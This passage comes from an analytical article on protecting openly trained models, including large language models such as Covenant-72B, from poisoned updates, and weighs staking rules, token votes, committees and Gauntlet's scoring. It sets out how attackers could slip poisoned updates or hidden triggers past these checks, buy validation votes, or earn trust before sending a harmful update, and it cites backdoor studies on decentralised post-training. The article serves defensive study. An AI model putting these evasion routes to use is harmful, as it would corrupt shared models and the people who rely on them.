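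In Proof-of-Improvement, a fixed rule and a public validation set decide who gets their stake back. If the rule accepts an update, the contributor recovers the stake s and receives a reward for each point by which the scores rose:

payment = s + Σ αₖ (M′ₖ − Mₖ).

Here Mₖ and M′ₖ are the values of score k before and after the update, and αₖ is the price of one point. In the earlier example, the update that caught one more attack raised accuracy by 1 point, precision by 0.4, recall by 2 and F1 by 1.2. At 0.01 ether (Ethereum's currency) per point, its contributor would earn about 0.046 ether. The money comes from stakes that other contributors have lost.

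Alhaidari and colleagues say in one passage that contributors lose their stake if their proposal fails, and in another that they lose it if any score falls. Only the first rule penalizes the many updates that change no score. If one honest update in ten raises a score and contributors forfeit their stake on each of the other nine, the reward has to be nine times the stake for them to break even.

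Honest contributors can avoid these losses by running the public check before they submit, but attackers can do the same. An attacker who checks first risks the stake only if someone else's update changes the model in the meantime. If the poisoned update passes, the attacker gets back the stake and receives the same reward as an honest contributor.

As a second defence, participants who stake tokens can vote to roll back a suspicious update and to add or change validation examples. The suggested time limit for a rollback is less than seven days, which may be too short to discover a hidden trigger or a slow attack. The penalty applies to updates that lower a score, so an attacker whose update passes the check but is later rolled back by a vote might still keep the stake.

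Alhaidari and colleagues call the validation set immutable in one place and let participants vote to amend it in another. An amendable set can cover new kinds of theft, but it is only as reliable as its voters. Alhaidari and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious buyer could acquire enough tokens to change the set or undo good updates. Such a buyer could add real thefts labelled as normal. The rule would then pay for updates that hide those thefts, and it would take the stakes of people who reported them correctly.

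### Buying the vote

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) manage smart contracts through votes by token holders, and attackers have bought votes several times. In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) studied 48 DAOs and described a July 2024 attack on Compound, a lending service. The attackers used 29 addresses, obtained about 564,000 voting tokens through exchanges and borrowed another 118,000. Their first two proposals failed, which probably made opponents complacent about the third. About 82% of the votes for the third proposal arrived in the last 34 minutes, and it passed by fewer than 50,000 votes.

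Borrowing tokens can be even faster than buying them. In *SoK*, a survey of 28 incidents, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) describe an attack on the Beanstalk currency project in April 2022. The attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion, which needs no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same transaction. The loan gave the attacker two thirds of the votes for long enough to make a profit of around $76 million. The survey also explains that small token holders may sell their votes cheaply because a single small vote rarely changes the result and its owner has little to lose if the attack succeeds.

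Token holders have also voted on questions of fact, which is closer to deciding whether a transaction was a theft. The betting site Polymarket settles disputed bets through a vote by holders of a token called UMA. In 2025, a market with $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine and the United States would reach a mineral deal settled as "yes", although they had not, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. ForkLog (2025) relays a claim that one holder cast a quarter of the votes through three accounts. A quarter is not a majority, so other voters must also have voted "yes", and the case may not have been a simple takeover.

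Some voting rules make a late takeover harder. Pahari and colleagues found DAOs that delay the start of voting, extend it if turnout reaches the required minimum late, or accept only votes against a proposal on the last day. Trusted guardians have also stopped attacks. Of ten attempts to take control by acquiring tokens, five failed, each because somebody could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. But a guardian has to pay attention. One of the successful attacks went through because the organisation's guardian did not cancel it.

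A guardian for the fraud detector could be allowed to block changes to the validation set but not make them. This would bring back a trusted party, though one with less power than a sponsor who writes the whole set.

Alhaidari and colleagues suggest quadratic voting or identity checks instead. Under quadratic voting, n votes cost n² tokens, so buying many votes is expensive. But quadratic voting needs identity checks too, because a buyer who splits 100 votes across 100 accounts pays 100 tokens instead of 10,000.

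### Judging by committee

Participants can also judge updates on their own private data, so there is no shared validation set to capture. *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a committee of participants that scores each update this way. Each update's official score is the median of the members' scores, and the participants with the best official scores can form the next committee.

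A hostile update needs the support of more than half the committee. Li and colleagues therefore argue that if most of the first committee is honest, it will admit only honest successors, who will do the same. But attackers can submit good updates until they hold a majority of seats, then give their accomplices high scores and fill the next committee with them.

Li and colleagues calculate that, with 1,000 participants, such a takeover becomes likely only when more than half are hostile. Small committees are more exposed. Their own attack experiment used 900 simulated devices, with 90 active in each round and 18 on the committee. If 18 seats go to random members of a large network, the chance of a hostile majority is as follows:

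| Hostile share of the network | In one round | At least once in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 30% | 2% | 19% |
| 40% | 13% | 76% |
| 50% | 41% | 99% |

In that experiment the devices learned to recognise handwritten characters, and hostile committee members gave hostile updates scores of 90% to 100%. The committee withstood a larger share of attackers than plain averaging or the median did. However, the attackers only added random noise to their updates, and honest members can detect that more easily than a targeted label flip.

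*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) lets every participant vote on which updates to keep. Someone who wants a model trained supplies a starting version and a public dataset. Each participant uses that dataset to train a "judge", a program that looks for unusual patterns in an update's gradients. The participants choose one judge by encrypted vote, test every update with it, and keep the updates that more than half of them approve. The scheme assumes that hostile participants are a minority, and it relies on the person who supplied the dataset, much as Harris and Waggoner's scheme relies on a sponsor.

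In tests on photographs of cats and dogs, the shared model stayed above 98% accuracy with up to 35% of participants hostile. Each hostile participant flipped only 35% of its labels, so at most about 12% of all labels were wrong. With 25% of participants hostile, the judge caught 95% to 100% of hostile updates for much of training, and its F1 was usually 70% to 75%. Those figures imply it also flagged roughly 20% to 30% of the honest updates.

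Rahman and colleagues' AntiFLipper needs no judges, but it relies on honest self-reporting. Each participant tests the current model on its own labelled data and sends the server the accuracy. If the model has been trained mainly on correctly labelled data, its predictions won't match flipped labels, so label flippers should report low accuracy. The server lowers the trust score of participants with below-average accuracy and raises it for those above average, by 0.1 times the squared difference from the average. It excludes anyone whose trust is very low in six rounds.

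With 100 participants, everyone starts with a trust score of 0.01. Suppose 60 honest participants report 97% and 40 hostile ones report 3%, for an average of about 59%. The hostile participants would lose 0.03 each, so the server sets their trust to zero. If one hostile participant instead falsely reports 100%, it gains about 0.016 while each honest participant gains about 0.014, so it ends up with more influence than an honest participant.

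Rahman and colleagues state that AntiFLipper can't detect false reports. They assume that protected software or hardware on each device runs the test and sends the true result. Under that assumption, in an experiment on handwritten digits with 100 participants, the method identified all 40 hostile participants by round 11 and excluded no honest ones. They tested it only with 40% of participants hostile. If a hostile majority shaped the model, honest participants would report low accuracy and lose their trusted status.

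### When a stake deters an attacker

A stake deters an attacker if the money at risk outweighs the expected gain, including any gain outside the system. Suppose an attack takes k updates, each with a stake s and a probability r of losing it, and then earns G with probability q. A purely financial attacker stays away if

k × r × s > q × G.

The slow attack described earlier took 41 updates to make the fraud detector miss one kind of theft. If each stake is $1,000 and one in ten is lost, the attacker expects to lose $4,100. With an average theft worth about $12.5 million, even a 50% chance of success is worth $6.25 million. To make the attack unprofitable, the stake would have to exceed $1.5 million per update, which hardly any honest contributor could afford. If the attacker tests every update privately and never loses a stake, no stake is large enough to make the attack unprofitable.

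Competitors can also gain from damaging the shared model, though usually less than a thief would. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) models firms that want an accurate model for themselves and inaccurate ones for their rivals. Each firm can send the server a distorted update and privately correct for its own distortion. In this model, rational firms often distort their updates so heavily that collaboration becomes useless.

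Dorner and colleagues propose a system of payments between firms that penalises apparent cheating. It builds on peer prediction, a method that rewards a report for helping to predict other people's reports. If everyone is honest, the payments cancel out on average, so honest firms don't pay to take part. The method needs no validation set, but it can't establish the truth independently. They cite an experiment in which human raters settled on dishonest strategies even though an honest equilibrium existed. The payments are also aimed at firms that want a good model, and a thief may not care about that.

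An attacker who succeeds may not lose the stake. *STAKESURE* (2024) analyses bribes to validators, the participants who confirm transactions on some blockchains. A validator who takes a bribe loses the stake if the attack fails but keeps it if the attack succeeds. Buying votes on a validation set could have the same effect, because the winning side decides which labels are correct and therefore which contributors lose their money.

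Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, identify three requirements for confiscating an attacker's stake without harming honest participants:

1. The violation must leave proof of who was responsible.
2. Honest participants must receive that proof before the attacker can withdraw the money.
3. They must then agree on a new state of the system without the attacker's stake.

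Blockchains can meet the first requirement when a validator signs two conflicting blocks, because the signatures prove the violation. Budish and colleagues show that a system can meet all three if attackers hold less than two thirds of the stake, honest stakeholders stay active, and messages arrive within a known time. They analyze what an attack costs, so whether an attack is still profitable depends on the attacker's gains elsewhere.

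A poisoned update is much harder to punish fairly. A wrong label doesn't prove bad intent, since an honest contributor may have misread an unusual transaction. The harm may appear only months later, after the attacker has withdrawn the stake. Holding stakes longer would help, but would also tie up honest contributors' money. Even then, participants would have to agree on which update caused the harm, and attackers might have bought some of their votes.

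Platforms can reduce what an attacker could gain without winning any vote. Harris suggests that users keep their own hidden test sets, or rely on an organisation that publishes ratings based on such sets. A lending service could test each new version of the fraud detector on its private records and keep using the old version if the new one misses more thefts. A thief would then have to get the poisoned model past both the public rule and the target's private test. Small services with few recorded thefts would learn little from their own tests, so they would still depend on someone else's rating.

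## Does this work for training large language models in the open?

Open participation can produce a good large language model. Covenant-72B, which anyone with enough hardware could help train, scores about as well on standard tests as some older models of similar size trained in conventional data centres. But no published experiment measures how well its training method works when half of the participants are hostile.

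### Scoring an update by its effect on the loss

That method, Gauntlet, runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in tokens for work on AI. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, explain how it scores updates. In each round, participants train copies of the shared model on text and publish their updates. A validator, which is a participant that checks other people's work, takes a small trial step with a single update Δ and measures the loss before and after:

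score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ).

A language model's loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The formula is Zeno's without the penalty for large updates. The trial step β is smaller than the real learning rate because one participant's update is noisier than an average of many. Larger trial steps gave more negative scores and less consistent rankings.

Scores still vary a lot from round to round, even when a participant changes nothing. The order within a round is more reliable, and participants who trained on more text tended to rank higher. The validator therefore tests five randomly chosen participants per round and enters their ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. Ratings build on results from many rounds, so a participant keeps its rating when the validator doesn't test it.

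### Exposing copied and fabricated work

Because updates are public, a participant could copy someone else's just before the round closes, or send the same update from several accounts. Gauntlet makes this unprofitable by assigning each participant its own portion of text every round. The validator scores the update on the assigned text and again on random text. Training usually helps most on the text a model has just seen, so honest work should score higher on the assigned text. The validator records +1 when it does and −1 when it doesn't, and keeps a running average:

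μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × (+1 or −1),

where γ sets how slowly old results fade. If an honest participant passes 80% of these comparisons, μ settles near 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. A copied update has no special connection to the copier's assigned text, so it passes about half the time and μ stays near zero. The same applies to an update invented without any training. The final score is μ times the OpenSkill rating, which leaves copiers with almost nothing however good the copied update is.

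This comparison is better at detecting participants who skip the work than those who poison the model, because a hostile participant could train on the assigned text, add some poisoned examples and still pass.

The validator also runs quick checks on a larger group. An update must arrive on time and in the right format. Each participant sends two values from every block of its model's parameters, which the validator compares with its own copy to check that the participant is no more than about three steps out of date. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row reduce it to 24% of its earlier value.

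### Ranking participants instead of rejecting updates

The 15 participants with the highest final scores contribute with equal weight to the next version of the model. Gauntlet first rescales their updates to the same length, so nobody can dominate the average by sending enormous numbers. An attacker might still concentrate an update on a small part of the model and outweigh the others there. The first large run further limited each update's influence by moving every parameter by the same fixed amount in every round and using the average only to determine the direction.

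A strict rule such as Proof-of-Improvement tests every update before it can change the model. Gauntlet tests only five updates per round, so at least ten of the 15 that enter the model are accepted based on their senders' earlier results. With 25 active participants, each has an 80% chance of avoiding the loss test in a given round and an 11% chance of avoiding it ten rounds in a row. An attacker could earn a high rating through honest work and then send one harmful update, which would probably enter the model before the rating fell.

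The ranking is also relative, so Gauntlet would still pick the top 15 participants even if every available update made the model worse. A strict rule would leave the model unchanged in that case.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge two remaining risks. Some malicious behaviour may not affect the scores, which would include most hidden triggers. A participant may also send a single bad update before its score drops, such as one large enough to disrupt the whole average. They report that rescaling greatly reduced the effect of faulty participants, but give no figures. They chose rescaling over more elaborate robust aggregation because many of those methods add computation or slow training.

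The controlled simulation had three participants: an ordinary one, one that trained on twice as much text, and one that was three rounds behind. The ratings separated them quickly, but none of the three was trying to do harm.

### One validator chooses the updates

Bittensor has several validators, which stake tokens and can lose money for dishonest or faulty work. A procedure called Yuma consensus combines their scores to decide how much each participant earns. But in the version that Lidin and colleagues ran, the validator with the largest stake supplied both the list of 15 contributors and the saved copies of the model that newcomers load. Consensus therefore protected the payments better than it protected the model. If that validator had been hostile, it could have filled the list with accomplices.

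It could also fail by accident. Covenant AI, which developed Gauntlet, used a similar arrangement for its 72-billion-parameter model. *Checkpoint-One*, its progress report on that run, describes a validator that became unstable, partly because it ran out of memory. This instability could leave participants with outdated copies of the model.

### Two open training runs

The first run trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, and participants needed no approval to join. Lidin and colleagues compared this model with one of about the same size that they trained conventionally for the same number of steps.

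| Test | Open run | Conventional training |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose how a passage continues) | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 59.2% | 58.9% |

The open run and conventional training gave nearly identical results, but the open run may have used more text. Conventional training used 120 billion tokens. The open run used an estimated 100 to 200 billion, and the exact total is unknown because participants choose how much to process.

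Covenant-72B is 60 times as large and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre processors. In a typical round, participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. They compressed the updates more than 146-fold so that ordinary internet connections could handle them.

In their report on this run, Lidin and colleagues compare the model with two trained in data centres, LLM360's K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, and two trained over the internet by approved participants only. One of the latter is INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* describes as the first model of its size trained collaboratively across the globe.

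| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Anyone | One organisation | One organisation | Approved participants | Approved participants |
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion | 40 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 32.7% | 24.2% |
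| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% | 44.8% | 31.1% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 70.3% | 63.7% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% | 63.3% | 57.0% |

Covenant-72B is close to K2 overall. It trails LLaMA-2-70B on three of these four tests, though that model trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU depends on its last 14 billion tokens of training, which used higher-quality text that included instructions, mathematics and code. Before that stage it scored 62.5%, below both data-centre models. The choice of text explains part of the result, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of open participation.

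These are also modest standards for 2026. In *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark calls the model "a bit old fashioned". Covenant AI later turned it into a chat assistant, but did that training itself, so the assistant's scores are weak evidence about open participation.

### What the runs leave untested

The participation figures from the Covenant-72B run are weak evidence that Gauntlet filtered out bad updates. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round, and Gauntlet used 16.9 of them. But it accepted at most 20 per round, so more than half of the unused updates would have been left out even if all of them had been good. Lidin and colleagues don't say how many of the rest were copied, faulty or hostile.

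The final model could therefore be good either because Gauntlet stopped serious attacks or because hardly anyone tried one. The hardware requirement probably kept casual vandals out. An attacker would need about 80 B200 processors to fill 10 of the 20 places with updates good enough to rank highly, unless the same machines could serve several accounts without failing the assigned-text check. The tests in the table would also miss an attack on a narrow topic.

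Researchers could make a direct measurement at a smaller scale by repeating the 1.2-billion-parameter run with a known share of hostile participants, raising that share past one half, and comparing the results with those of an honest run.

### Controlled attacks on open training

The two closest published experiments tested attacks on other forms of open training, and both come largely from Gensyn, a company that works on decentralised AI. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which participants share written answers and the model learns from those that earn a high reward. When one in four participants was hostile, the honest participants' models picked up unwanted behaviour, which in one case appeared in nearly every answer. The poisoned answers were still correct, so a check on correctness alone would have rewarded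 them.

Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. One checks whether the shared model could plausibly have written an answer, which works only if everyone has the same model. The other uses a separate language model to judge each answer. The judge blocked two of the four attacks, and the models eventually unlearned a third. The judge failed against the fourth, which used correct but needlessly long answers. In a separate test, it accepted fewer than 4% of the poisoned answers from two of the attacks, but it also rejected a quarter of the good honest ones. The attackers did not try to fool the judge.

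*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) found that a participant who controlled only one section of a small language model could plant a hidden trigger that barely changed validation loss and partly survived later safety training.

Gauntlet was not the target of either study, but both attacks succeeded with a hostile minority and without an obvious loss of quality.

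### The dispute over who controls the network

Covenant AI left Bittensor on April 9, 2026, a month after publishing its report on the 72-billion-parameter model. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group that manages network upgrades. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending token rewards for Covenant AI's projects. Both men were co-authors of the Gauntlet paper. Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours.

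The next day, Steeves denied that he could suspend rewards, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his holdings in the projects because they weren't running and were destroying nearly all the tokens set aside for participants. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* describes destroying these tokens as a deliberate policy between training runs, with the share destroyed rising from 95% to 100% if anyone was caught gaming the system. Steeves didn't respond to the broader claim about control over upgrades.

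The dispute exposes a risk that no acceptance rule can remove. Whoever controls the network's software or rewards can change the rule or drive away the people who run it. The dispute doesn't involve a poisoned update, and it's unclear from the published accounts who was right.

### A strict rule for whole models

The part of Bittensor that trained Covenant-72B has since adopted a strict accept-or-reject rule. Under the new system, Teutonic, participants train the current best model however they like and submit a complete replacement. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the documentation for the resulting model, describes the test as a duel:

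1. The current model and the challenger process the same passages, each 2,048 tokens long.
2. The evaluator calculates how much lower the challenger's loss is on each passage.
3. It then draws 10,000 random resamples of those differences and averages each one, which shows how much the result could vary by chance.
4. The challenger wins only if a cautious estimate of its average improvement, near the bottom of that range, exceeds 0.0015.

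The passages come from a pool of more than four trillion tokens, and their selection depends on the submission's blockchain record, so a participant can't easily prepare for the exact passages. Repeated testing makes a small validation set less reliable, but this pool is large enough to avoid much of that problem.

Between June 2 and August 10, 2026, the system ran 2,163 duels and accepted 203 challengers, or 9.4%. The organisers changed the mix of test passages during this period, so the gains can't simply be added together. Had the mix stayed the same, the acceptances would imply a total fall in loss of at least about 0.30. The organisers named the 191st winner as the best version, which suggests that the last 12 winners passed the test without making the model better overall.

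That version has 8.6 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as Covenant-72B, but averages 62.3% on 11 tests, against 57.6% for the larger model. Some of the lead could come from training on the test questions, because participants chose their own data and dendriteholdings doesn't document any check for this.

The drawback of this strictness is that Teutonic discarded the training behind 1,960 losing challengers, while Gauntlet can combine the work of up to 20 participants in every round. The documentation doesn't include a count of the hostile challengers among the losers, so the 91% rejection rate doesn't measure resistance to poisoning.
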